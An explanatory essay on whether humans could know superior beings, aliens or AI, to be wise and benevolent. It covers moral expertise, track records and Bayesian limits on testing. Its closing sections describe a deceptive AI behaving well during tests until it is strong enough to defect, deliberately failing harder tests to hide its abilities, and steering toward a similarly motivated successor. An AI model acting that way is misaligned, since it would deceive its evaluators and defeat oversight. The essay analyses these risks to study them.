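# Whether humans could ever know superior beings to be wiser and benevolent

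## The thought experiment and what it takes for granted

The question of whether humans could ever know superior beings to be wiser and benevolent belongs to both ethics and the theory of knowledge. A superior being is one whose general intelligence far exceeds that of any human, whether or not its values are good. It is benevolent if it cares about the good of others as an end in itself. It has moral wisdom if it reliably judges what is right or good, which is a different ability from general intelligence.

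The question comes from a story that the English philosopher Bernard Williams told at the end of *The Human Prejudice* (2002), a lecture at Princeton University. In the story, kind and far-sighted visitors from another planet study humanity and conclude that they ought to reform it, and then that they ought to remove it. Williams tells his audience that the visitors have these qualities, but people who met them would have no narrator to rely on.

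Williams also told the story to answer the charge of speciesism, the claim that people who give special weight to human beings merely for being human are prejudiced, much as racists and sexists are. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, had pressed that charge for decades. Singer is a utilitarian, which means he holds that the right act is the one with the best balance of happiness over suffering for everyone it affects, animals included. Williams replied that human beings matter more to humans, and that humans don't need a scale of importance built into the universe to justify this attitude, since there is no such scale. No other creature on Earth can argue against the attitude, so Williams imagined some that could.

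### Reform, then removal

He begins with cases he finds easy. If the visitors come to destroy humanity, as in the film *Independence Day*, humans defend themselves. If they come to help, and humans can see that they are helping, there is no difficulty either. In a harder case, the visitors' faces seem to seethe with worms, but they turn out to be benevolent and want to live closely with humans.

The next visitors, who matter most to the argument, are moderately good-looking by human standards, extremely benevolent and reasonable, and much more successful than humans at running peaceable societies. Long experience has taught them that they need to run these societies themselves, because too much self-assertion by a species, or too much cultural independence, leads to disorder and destruction. So they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and of as many cultural and other peculiarities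 as necessary. Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters. He asks whether the opponents of speciesism would collaborate on principle, and not merely because resistance was hopeless.

The collaborators would need arguments that they shared with both the aliens and other humans, so they would probably appeal to moral principles that hold for any rational creature. Such principles would not be enough to settle how two very different species should live together, and the best available arrangement might be a non-aggression pact at a safe distance. If the two species did live together, nothing guarantees that the shared principles would justify human prejudices, or even require tolerating them. The aliens may see from long experience that tolerating such prejudices leads to instability and injustice, and Williams grants that on these assumptions humans should agree to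 give them up.

In the second step, Williams keeps the same visitors but changes their remedy. They are benevolent, fair-minded, far-sighted and well informed about human history, and they may come to understand that human prejudices cannot be reformed and that nothing will improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Williams argues that a believer in universal moral principles might agree with them, though neither the aliens nor the believer would have to reach this view. A believer who was reluctant to agree could not be sure that the reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams then asks his listeners which side they are on.

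### What Williams supplies

Williams stipulates almost everything that a person in the story would most want to know about the visitors, including their benevolence, fairness, foresight, long experience and knowledge of human history. He offers evidence only that they are technologically advanced, since "they got here, after all". A spacecraft overhead is good evidence of engineering and the intelligence behind it, but hardly of kindness.

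His verbs matter too, because a listener who accepts them has already granted that the aliens are right. The aliens "see" that toleration leads to injustice and "understand" that human prejudices are unreformable, and nobody can see or understand that something is so unless it is so. If the aliens only "believed" these things, the second step would be an opinion held by some powerful strangers.

Williams also never asks how humans could be sure of the aliens' motives, though he does ask whether reluctant humans could be sure of their own. This is fair enough for his purpose, since he wants to find out what a universal moralist would conclude once every excuse is gone, and doubts about the aliens would be an excuse.

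Scattered remarks in the lecture suggest how people might learn what such visitors were like. Some would help "in terms that we can recognize as help". They might cure a disease, for example, and humans could judge the result by standards they already hold. The repulsive visitors would take longer to judge, but Williams supposes that if humans wait long enough to find out what these creatures are doing, they may gather that the creatures are benevolent. When he first mentions aliens with a view of human affairs, he calls it "quite vital" to add that it would be a point of view "we could respect".

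These suggestions are weakest where people would need them most. Few would recognise the loss of their culture as help, and anyone who did so on the aliens' word would already be trusting the aliens' judgment above their own. Waiting may show that the aliens consistently mean well without showing what their good will would lead to. Williams adds that the repulsive visitors might be benevolent and still aim to make the world more disgusting. Humans would also have to grant respect by human standards, and Williams denied that ethics could be justified by any others.

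### Singer's conditional acceptance

Singer responded to the challenge in 2009 in *Peter Singer Under Fire*, a volume of replies to his critics. Christopher Grau quotes the passage in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), a defence of Williams. Singer finds it "fantastic to imagine" that a fair-minded, well-informed and far-sighted judge could ever see removing humanity as the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. If this were the case, he writes, humans should set aside the instinct to back their own tribe or species and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

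Singer's phrase "if this really were the case" can be read in two ways. He may mean "if such a judge really did decide so", in which case the judge's decision alone settles what humans ought to do. Or he may mean "if there really were no alternative", in which case the judge has to be right and humans need some reason to think so.

Fourteen years later, Singer's answer was closer to the second reading. In *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen put the story to him and said he did not think he knew any utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side. Singer replied that Cowen had just met one. He was assuming that the aliens are wiser than humans, know how to make the world better for everyone, and give full weight to human interests, rather than discounting them as humans discount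 the interests of animals. Even then, he would support the aliens only if their calculations were right.

Cowen objected that Singer had described the aliens too favorably. "They may or may not be wise," he said. In his version they were only happier than humans, with less stress and depression, and would do better with the Earth. Cowen would still side with the humans. Singer said he would side with the aliens if their rule would produce more happiness overall, because their interest would then coincide with the universal good. When Cowen asked how anyone knows that there is a universal good, Singer answered that anyone who calls one species happier than another already assumes a common measure of happiness. If no such measure could be used, he said, he would not know what to do.

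Cowen changes the story more than it seems, because his humans need not rely on the aliens' judgment of what would be best, as Williams's must. Instead, somebody must measure happiness in two species and work out the total. Grau also discusses a reply to Williams by the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who likewise considers the worth of the lives at stake. Savulescu suggests that there might be reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. Neither argument requires wise aliens, but in both, someone whom humans have reason to trust must establish that the other lives are better.

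Singer can accept the conclusion without expecting anyone to face it. A New York Review of Books review of the 2009 volume quotes him reasoning the same way about torture. He supports a rule that torture is always wrong, because police and guards tend to abuse prisoners and torture is unlikely to yield useful information. But he also thinks he ought to torture a terrorist in the "highly improbable" case where nothing else would stop a nuclear bomb in New York. For Singer, what a person ought to do when the facts are given can differ from the best rule for people who have to find them out. His answer to Williams takes the facts as given and doesn't address how anyone would establish that the aliens had calculated correctly.

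Williams and Singer disagree about whether loyalty to one's species could justify resisting aliens who were wise, benevolent and right. Their dispute arises only once someone has established that the aliens have all these qualities, so we can set it aside while we consider whether anyone could establish that.

### Four questions in one phrase

"Wiser and benevolent" combines four questions. Are the aliens more intelligent than humans? Are they better judges of right and wrong? Do they care about humans? And is this particular verdict correct?

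Intelligence is the easiest of these qualities to establish, but it settles the least. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued for vegetarianism by pointing out that if humans may eat animals because animals are less intelligent, then visitors as far above humans in intelligence may eat humans. Williams doubted that the argument worked, and thought it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights if they proposed to eat people. People would defend themselves. Even great intelligence would not show that the visitors were wise or kind.

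The evidence for the aliens' moral judgment is their record of running peaceable societies, which supports some of their beliefs better than others. Centuries of administration could show that cultural independence tends to cause disorder, since that is a claim about cause and effect. The record is weaker evidence that people ought to give up their independence for the sake of order. That is a judgment about which of two goods matters more, and rulers could get it wrong and still run a peaceable society.

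Humans can take comfort from a being's care for others only if that care includes them. In the second step, things get better "in this part of the universe", but Williams does not specify for whom, and humans will not be there to enjoy it. A being might care a great deal about conscious life in general but give human interests very little weight. Singer ruled this out by assuming that the aliens give them full weight. A being might also have only one of care and good judgment. The repulsive visitors mean well but might spoil the world by human standards, while a cold but perceptive being might know exactly what would be good for humans and not mind whether they got it.

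Whether humanity should be removed is a separate question from whether the aliens are wise and benevolent. Williams allows that informed and benevolent aliens need not conclude that it should, so two groups of them could disagree, and one would be wrong. Cowen's aliens are merely happier than humans, but in Singer's view they ought to prevail if that would produce more happiness overall, whether or not they are wise or care about anyone else.

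The visitors' character therefore matters more the less humans can check their reasoning. If humans can follow the whole calculation, they can judge the verdict directly, whoever produced it. Otherwise they have only the visitors' word, which is as trustworthy as the visitors' moral judgment and good will. The verdict is likely to rest on knowledge that no human has, since such knowledge is the main reason for listening to superior beings.

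### Certainty and confidence enough to act

Knowing that the aliens are wise and benevolent could mean being certain of it or having good enough grounds to act on it. Certainty is too high a standard to be of much use, since patients consent to operations without being certain that the surgeon is competent and means well. Humans cannot be certain about friends or governments either, so a sceptic who thinks the aliens pose a special problem has to argue that no evidence could make humans confident enough to accept what the aliens propose.

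Williams relies on the claim that the reluctant moralist could not be certain of being free from prejudice. This is true, but it does not follow that the moralist should give in to the aliens, because people can doubt their own impartiality and doubt the aliens' judgment even more. What they should do depends on how the two doubts compare and on what they stand to lose.

Singer made a related point later in his conversation with Cowen, though he was no longer talking about aliens. He said that whether people should aim directly at the best outcome or keep to established rules depends on how confident they are that they can get it right. When they cannot be sure, they should sometimes follow rules of thumb and do what is generally accepted. His example of someone who had been too confident was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose exchange had collapsed the year before.

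Cowen described to Singer an imaginary wager he had once offered Bankman-Fried. A super being offers a 51 per cent chance of a second Earth, as happy as the first, against a 49 per cent chance of losing the existing one. The expected number of Earths is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, slightly more than one, so a person who maximises expected value accepts. The same reasoning applies each time the being offers to double the stake again. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is about 1.22, but the chance that any of them survives is about one in 840. Bankman-Fried said that he would keep playing. Singer thought we could learn more about gambling than about utilitarianism from the example, and did not claim to have solved the paradox.

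That wager has known odds and an honest dealer, yet "more likely than not" still seems too little to stake a world on. People weighing the aliens' verdict would not know the odds, and they would also be trying to find out whether the aliens were honest. They might reasonably trust the aliens enough to take their advice on running a city, but not enough to let them edit human culture, let alone carry out the second step.

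## The view that only the wise can recognise the wise

Some philosophers doubt that people could ever find out whether someone is morally wiser than they are. On their view, it takes moral wisdom to recognise moral wisdom, so the people who most need a wise adviser are the least able to pick one. People who took the aliens' advice on running a city could see whether the city ran better, but it would be harder for them to find out whether the aliens were better judges of right and wrong.

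The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Critias tells Socrates that temperance, a Greek virtue of self-control and good sense, is a knowledge of knowledge, which lets people tell what they and others know and do not know. Socrates can see the appeal, because people with this ability would attempt only what they understood and leave the rest to those who knew how to do it, and their households and cities would be free from error.

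A doctor understands health and disease, so questions about knowledge in general would not help people tell a real doctor from a pretender. They would have to look at cases of health and disease, and ask whether what the supposed doctor said was true and what he did was right. Critias agrees that nobody could do this without knowing medicine. It follows that only a doctor can recognise a doctor, and that people can recognise expertise only in a "fellow-artist", someone who practises their own craft.

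This argument goes too far when applied to medicine. A patient who knows no medicine can still tell that a fever has gone, and a town can notice which doctor's patients keep dying. The argument is more convincing for the knowledge of good and evil, which Plato has Socrates identify later in the dialogue as the only science through which people live well and happily. A town cannot count a moral adviser's bad decisions unless it already knows which ones were bad.

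### The credentials problem

In 2007 the American philosopher Michael Cholbi turned this worry into an argument about moral advice, which he called the credentials problem. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, quotes the argument's starting point, that people mainly want reliable moral advice from a moral expert and that nobody who fails to provide it counts as one.

Experts don't need such advice from one another. Two quantum physicists may disagree, but each knows enough to assess what the other says, so neither has to take anything on trust. Non-experts do need the advice, at least in complex situations, but they know too little to tell whether it is correct. So the only people who can recognise a moral expert are those who don't need one. This holds whether or not moral experts exist. Williams's aliens could be as wise as he says, and the humans would still be unable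 to tell.

Cholbi also thinks that philosophers usually ask too little of a moral expert. On the usual account, an expert must give reliably correct advice and be able to justify it, but need not care about following it herself. If a moral expert must also be moved by her own judgments, a perceptive but cold being would not qualify.

This stricter account seems to give novices something to look for, since they can often see whether people live by their own principles. Cholbi denies that this solves their problem. Living by one's principles is a sign of sincerity, but sincere people can have bad principles. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, made a similar point in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast Bio(un)ethical, when they asked her about ethicists who do not live up to their own views. She said that doctors who smoke outside the hospital are still medical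 experts, and that even if Peter Singer lived meticulously by his principles, we might wonder whether they were true. If Williams's aliens governed themselves exactly as they proposed to govern humans, humans would learn that the aliens believed in their methods.

The credentials problem is weakest where it divides people into those who know enough and those who do not. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that both expertise and ignorance come in degrees. Someone may judge well enough to see that a friend judges a little better, and may recognise a good answer when the friend explains it, even if they would not have found it alone. The argument is therefore too strong as a claim about all moral advice. It has more force when the gap between adviser and advised is very wide, as it would be with a superior being whose reasons humans could not follow.

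### Looking outside

McGrath believes that moral questions have objective answers. She argued in 2011, in a passage quoted in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, that if there are "deep and unobvious moral facts", we should expect some people to be better placed than others to discover them. Beings with superior minds and long experience would be natural candidates for moral expertise. McGrath thinks the difficulty lies in finding out who the experts are.

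McGrath's explanation depends on what she calls an independent check, a way to test someone's judgments without relying on the judgments in dispute. In a 2008 passage quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she writes that experts are easiest to identify where people have such a check, "one not itself subject to significant controversy". She says we have no such check for moral expertise.

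She gave everyday examples in her interview with Pierson and Gibert. If a weather app predicts rain within half an hour, its user can go outside and see, without consulting another app. Cobblers may have rival theories of shoemaking, but a customer can find out whose shoes are comfortable and durable. But Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who follows Immanuel Kant, has a theory that gives different answers from Singer's. To decide which of the two philosophers is more reliable, people have to use their own moral judgment, which is not an independent check.

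Lackey observes that people who disagree about a moral question often disagree just as much about the surrounding issues, and about who the experts are. They may then have no point of agreement to start from.

A person with bad moral judgment will find it harder to choose a good guide than a person with a bad sense of direction, who can notice which guides reach the destination. As Pierson put it to McGrath, people who are unreliable about morality will take other unreliable people for experts, because those are the ones who agree with them. Lackey gives the example of someone raised among white supremacists, who may conscientiously conclude that the group's teachings are the best guide to the truth, because the group also taught her how to assess them.

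In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if it takes expertise to evaluate the experts. A subject is an island only if non-experts have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another subject where they do have a test. Nguyen considers morality a plausible candidate, but he rejects the view that people on such an island can never find good advice. He argues that they have some resources, though they run a serious risk of choosing bad experts.

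McGrath is also only partly sceptical. She told Pierson and Gibert that morality differs from other subjects only in degree, because the world provides some feedback. Unrest in a society, for example, is evidence that the society is unjust, so the aliens' peaceful societies count in their favour. But calm would be less reliable evidence of justice once the aliens had begun to reform people, because they might have removed the traits that lead people to protest.

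### Five ways for a novice to choose

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman took up Plato's question about the doctor and was more hopeful about answering it. He asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He had human specialists in mind, and some of this evidence is much less useful for judging a superior being.

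Novices cannot verify the specialised claims in an expert's argument or easily judge how well they support its conclusion. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but he is wary of relying on speed and fluency, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can display without knowing much.

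A superior being would out-argue any human whether it was right or wrong, so winning would be evidence that it was intelligent, not that it was right. Humans might learn more by watching two equally able beings of this kind argue opposite sides, since neither could win by intelligence alone. This would help only if true claims were easier to defend than false ones.

Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, gives reasons to doubt this. Suppose a scientist debates someone who believes the Earth is flat. The flat-Earther has only a few well-known arguments to prepare for, and the replies only have to seem plausible to the audience. The scientist has to be ready for any number of bad arguments, and the flat-Earther may answer each rebuttal with another excuse invented on the spot. Someone who is free to say anything can therefore have the advantage over someone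 who keeps to the facts. Harris adds that pretenders can now use large language models to help produce credible-looking arguments.

Goldman uses simple probability theory to show why the number of experts on one side can mislead. The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose an expert would accept a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Her acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in favour of the claim. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the ratio rises to 4 × 4 = 16.

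But suppose the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does. Once the first has accepted the claim, the disciple is certain to accept it, whether or not it is true, so his agreement has a ratio of 1 / 1 = 1. The total stays at 4 however many disciples there are. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. He adds that the agreement of followers who agree with the guru only some of the time also adds nothing if they agree no more often when he is right than when he is wrong.

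The agreement of a billion aliens who grew up in one civilisation and learned their ethics from the same teachers might be little better evidence than one alien's opinion, because their views would not be independent. Agreement between two civilisations that had never met would be better evidence, but humans would still need some reason to think that each was a better moral judge than a coin toss. Agreement can only strengthen a reason for trust that humans already have. If one alien's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, it is no evidence either way, and a billion independent opinions like it also have a combined ratio of 1.

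Degrees and professional licences have the same limitation. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what the experts consider fundamental. A patient can rely on a medical degree because doctors in general have a record of curing people. Harris notes that laypeople struggle to distinguish real credentialing bodies from phony ones. The aliens might have academies of ethics that award honours for wisdom, but these honours would add almost nothing unless humans had first verified the judgment of some of the aliens who awarded them.

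**Interests and biases.** Novices can often find out what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can see why this difference matters without knowing anything about cancer.

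This method works for moral judgments too. For example, according to Sherman (2014) in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, McGrath granted that abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. Sherman points out that nobody has an independent check to show that money distorts moral views, but people know that it distorts other views and can reasonably infer that it distorts moral ones too.

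Humans should ask what the aliens would gain from removing them. A plan to settle on the Earth afterwards would be a reason for suspicion. That reason would disappear if the aliens wanted nothing humans had, provided humans understood alien interests well enough to be sure. But the same test also gives a reason to distrust humans' own judgment, since they have the largest possible stake in the outcome. Cholbi mentions the saying that a lawyer who represents himself has a fool for a client, and McGrath recalls Montaigne's advice to settle a quarrel by asking a passing stranger. A disinterested alien might judge the case for removal more fairly than any human, even if it were no wiser. However, the test can only reveal reasons for distrust, and a being that passed it might still have poor judgment.

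Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence that a novice can have, because people can check the record of someone whose methods they do not understand. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2001 only an astronomer could have said whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. Novices can also check whether a repair suggested by a mechanic fixes the car. If someone keeps getting such answers right, and there are too many possible answers for luck to explain it, novices can conclude that this person knows something they do not.

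A superior being could easily build up an impressive record of this kind, and some of it would bear on moral questions. Whether human prejudices are incurable, for example, is largely a question of fact. If the aliens had correctly predicted the results of a hundred attempts at social reform, people would have good reason to believe their prediction about the next one. Links like this to checkable subjects make Nguyen's islands less isolated.

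As with the aliens' record of government, though, being right about the facts would not show that they had weighed one good against another correctly. No observation could confirm that judgment in the way that seeing an eclipse confirms a prediction of one. If the aliens removed humanity, no people would be left to judge the result. If they reformed human culture instead, people might well call the reform a success, but they would be using values that the aliens had helped to shape.

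### Displays of good thinking

A layperson might also consider how an expert behaves when challenged. The philosopher David Matheson suggested in 2005 that laypeople should look for experts who take opposing views seriously and admit past mistakes. This seems sensible, since people who never admit their mistakes are unlikely to learn from them. Harris argues that following this advice will often lead laypeople to trust the wrong person.

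Harris gives two reasons. The first is that pretenders can easily fake intellectual virtue, the traits that make someone a good thinker. Promoters of conspiracy theories present themselves as open to every possibility, urge people to think for themselves, and challenge scientists to public debates. The second is that real experts often look closed-minded. Many biologists refuse to debate creationists and tell the public to trust the science, so someone who cannot judge the evidence may see the creationist as the more honest inquirer.

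Experts cannot easily solve this by behaving more like their rivals. A scientist who accepted nothing on the word of other scientists would spend her career repeating their experiments. If she gave every discredited idea a fresh hearing, she would waste much of her time and might come to believe some of them. Harris concludes that the traits that win a layperson's trust are not necessarily the ones that make inquiry successful. His examples show that displays of these traits are easy to put on, but they come from a few heated controversies, so they do not establish how often such displays mislead people in general.

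The way alien visitors talked with humans would be weak evidence of their judgment, even without any deception. Humans would probably be charmed by visitors who listened patiently, admitted that they had once made terrible mistakes, and invited every objection, but a foolish visitor with good manners could do all of this. A wise one might be curt because it had settled the same objections thousands of years earlier on other planets.

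### Agreement on easy cases

Still, people do seem to recognise others as better moral judges than themselves. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) denies that moral philosophers are moral experts, but he rejects the argument that they lack expertise because nobody has a clear way to identify moral experts.

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, gives the example of someone who is unsure whether to become a vegetarian and spends weeks learning the facts, comparing similar cases, looking for biases in her own thinking and talking to people she respects. She does this because she expects it to make her a better judge of the question, and afterwards she can usually see what she had overlooked. She has recognised her future self as a superior moral judge. Lohmar argues that moral philosophers have the same advantages over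 the average person and several more, including training, access to the literature and expert critics.

The example disproves the claim that nobody can ever recognise better moral judgment than their own. But the woman in it trusts her future self partly because they share a starting point and she will carry out every step herself. She has less reason to trust a stranger who has merely thought for longer. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that many philosophy professors have all the knowledge, logical skill and time for reflection that anyone could ask for, and still disagree about all kinds of ethical questions. Some of them must be wrong. A superior being could likewise have every advantage on Lohmar's list and still reach the wrong answer.

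Another reply is that humans and superior beings would probably agree about a great deal, and humans could use this overlap as a check. Cholbi himself says that simple moral knowledge is widespread. Almost everyone knows that there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people, and in favour of keeping promises. If the superior beings thought it fine to torture children for fun, humans could dismiss them as moral guides without being moral experts. If they gave sensible answers to a hundred simple moral questions, this would surely be some evidence that they were good guides.

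If a being agreed with humans on a hundred easy yes-or-no questions, that would be strong evidence against some suspicions but no evidence against others. A being that answered by tossing a coin would have about one chance in 10^30 of agreeing on all of them, so humans could safely rule out coin-tossing. But they might instead need to decide whether the being judges well about everything, or judges well about ordinary matters but cares too much about order and so is wrong about whether to remove humanity. Either kind of being would condemn torture and keep its promises. The hundred answers are equally probable on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand more easy questions would not change it.

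Human moral theories already show this pattern. Utilitarians and Kantians both condemn slavery and cruelty, but they disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Someone who had heard them discuss only slavery could not have predicted the disagreement. Cholbi's point about common knowledge also counts against the overlap reply, because if nearly everyone can answer the easy questions, an expert has to know significantly more.

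Harder questions make a better test. Pierson and Gibert quote a passage in which McGrath describes two people who have often disagreed about moral issues. If one has usually come around to the other's view after further reflection, experience or discussion, she may reasonably think the other is more likely to be right about the issues they still disagree on. This is a kind of track record that covers cases once in dispute. Humans who had lived alongside the aliens for several generations might have such a record.

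But the person keeping this record uses her current opinions to judge who was right. If those opinions have got worse, she will count each change for the worse as evidence that her friend was right. A very persuasive friend could change her mind whether or not he was right, and a superior being might be very persuasive. The record is also most informative about issues similar to those already settled. Aliens who had been right about punishment and the treatment of animals would deserve to be heard on many subjects, but nobody would have seen them judge anything much like the removal of a species.

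Pierson suggested to McGrath that utilitarians may be ahead of their time on other questions, since they were early supporters of many causes that later won wide acceptance, including animal welfare, prison reform and women's rights. McGrath agreed that such a record would count in favour of their view, but said one would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others. She also imagined that utilitarians might say people think they are wrong about the surgeon cutting up the healthy patient only because utilitarians are again ahead of their time.

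The aliens could say the same about removing humanity, and Williams's reluctant moralist could not prove them wrong. But a mistaken utilitarian or alien could use this defence just as well as a correct one. Humans who accepted it could no longer use the overlap as a check, because they would count agreement as a sign of the aliens' wisdom and disagreement as a sign of their own backwardness.

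## The view that good conduct cannot prove good values

The same act can come from different motives, so good conduct cannot prove that the aliens are benevolent, even if people can recognize kindness more easily than wisdom. A visitor who cures a disease may care about the patients or may need healthy workers. Curing a second disease would not show which, because a visitor with either motive would do it. The two motives would lead to different conduct only when the visitor stopped needing workers.

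### From the chicken to the impostor

The simplest version of this worry involves no deception. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food when it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life. At last the man wrings its neck instead. Russell remarked that the chicken would have done better with "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". Animals and people expect what has happened many times to happen again, and this expectation can mislead them.

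The chicken was right about its meals for almost its whole life, but it did not know why it was being fed. If the man was feeding it in order to eat it, each meal was as much a sign of that plan as of kindness. He did not need to win its trust, and would have fed it the same way even if it had expected nothing. The chicken could have learned more by finding out what had happened to older chickens than by counting its own meals.

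A being that gains from trust has a further reason to act well, and economists modelled this before philosophers applied it to AI. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, began with the common observation that players may try to get a reputation for being "tough" or "benevolent" early in a long game. Some standard models could not explain this behaviour, but it appeared when the players were slightly uncertain about what the others wanted. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust an agent with unknown motives that can show its reliability only through its actions. The agent benefits from building a reputation by being useful and accurate, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

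In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about AI systems far more capable than humans in nearly every field. He was answering the suggestion that engineers could test such a system repeatedly in a controlled environment and release it only if it proved friendly. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog by the Irish legal scholar John Danaher, quotes his reply that behaving nicely during such tests is a useful step "for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike". An unfriendly system would behave well until it was too strong for human opposition to matter. Bostrom called this change of conduct the treacherous turn.

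He also described less obvious ways a system might mislead its testers, which Danaher (2015) discusses in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. A system might deliberately fail some of the harder tests so that nobody would worry about its abilities. It might even encourage its own destruction if it expected the engineers to build another system with similar goals. An impostor also does not have to hate anyone. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes the danger from a superintelligence with strange goals as "not malice, but indifference".

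Greater intelligence makes good values easier to fake. A more intelligent impostor is less likely to contradict itself or expose itself by giving in to a small temptation, because it can foresee more of people's checks and recognise when it would gain more by waiting. Good conduct is therefore weakest as evidence about the beings that could do the most damage if humans misjudged them.

### What a clean record is worth

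Bayes' rule makes it possible to work out how much weaker the evidence becomes. The rule tells people how to revise their confidence when they get new evidence. In its simplest form, they multiply the odds they gave a hypothesis beforehand by the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Good conduct therefore supports benevolence only to the extent that a being pretending to be benevolent would have been likely to behave worse.

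Suppose humans initially think a being is equally likely to be benevolent or an impostor. Suppose also that a benevolent being always acts well, while an impostor acts badly on 5 per cent of occasions, independently of what it did before. The chance that an impostor acts well on 60 occasions in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. A benevolent being would certainly do so, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.046, or about 22. After 60 good acts, the odds of benevolence are therefore about 22 to 1, and confidence in it has risen from 50 to about 96 per cent.

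If a fifth of impostors never slip while they still need trust, the chance that an impostor keeps a clean record for 60 occasions rises to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.046), or about 0.237. Confidence in benevolence after such a record is then 1 / 1.237, or about 81 per cent. A longer record shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the 0.2, so confidence can never exceed 1 / 1.2, or about 83 per cent.

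The clean record mainly rules out careless impostors. At the start, there was a 10 per cent chance that the being was a flawless impostor. After 60 clean occasions, that chance has risen to about 16 per cent, because the record has ruled out most of the alternatives without counting against this one. The chance that the being will act well on the next occasion is above 99.8 per cent, provided it still has something to gain from trust, but humans who concluded that its motives were good would still have about a 16 per cent chance of being wrong.

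Even if every impostor sometimes slips, a clean record is weaker evidence when slips are rarer. If an impostor slipped on 1 per cent of occasions, 60 clean occasions would raise confidence only to about 65 per cent, and humans would need about 300 to reach 96 per cent. If it slipped on one occasion in a thousand, they would need more than 3,000.

These figures also assume that every occasion is a real test. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a player who announces what it will do and then acts. An honest player does what it announced, while an opportunistic one can do as it likes. In the published version, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) note that when a player keeps its word, observers have more reason to think it honest if they expected an opportunist to break its word, but they learn nothing if they expected an opportunist to keep it too. Good conduct on sixty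 occasions would therefore leave the odds unchanged if an impostor had no reason to misbehave on any of them. For the same reason, good conduct is better evidence when an impostor would have to give up more for it than a benevolent being would.

Even a benevolent being would not have a spotless record. Fudenberg and colleagues show that players who have to make promises before they know what will be possible may expect to lose some of their reputation even if they keep their word whenever they can. If humans treated a single apparent slip as proof of imposture, they would reject some benevolent beings, but forgiving slips would let impostors get away with more.

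The starting even odds are also an assumption. If humans had reason to give 9 to 1 odds on benevolence beforehand, the ceiling would rise from 83 to about 98 per cent. At even odds, it would be 99.9 per cent if only one impostor in a thousand behaved flawlessly. Good conduct is therefore useful evidence, but how confident it can make humans depends on how common impostors are among such beings and what share of them behave flawlessly. Humans cannot learn either number by watching one being behave well.

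People disagree about how likely a superior being is to be benevolent before they have seen how it behaves. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a being's intelligence gives humans no reason to expect kindness. Danaher has some sympathy for the opposite view. He believes that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover and act on them. Someone who agreed with Danaher would initially think benevolence more likely than someone who agreed with Bostrom would, and they might still disagree about whether to trust the being after seeing the same flawless record.

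### A theorem about testing

In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro stated the worry formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims are the ones its makers intended. He uses "normative indistinguishability" for cases where two different hypotheses about a system's alignment predict identical probabilities for everything its testers can observe.

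His theorem has three assumptions. The testers observe the system in only a finite set of interactions. The system's behaviour can depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested, even if the signal is unreliable. At least two hypotheses about the system predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour in some untested ones. Therefore, no such test can show which of these hypotheses is true.

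If two systems are equally likely to give each response at each step of every tested interaction, they are equally likely to produce any given transcript. No method of scoring the transcripts can then do better than chance at telling the two systems apart, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

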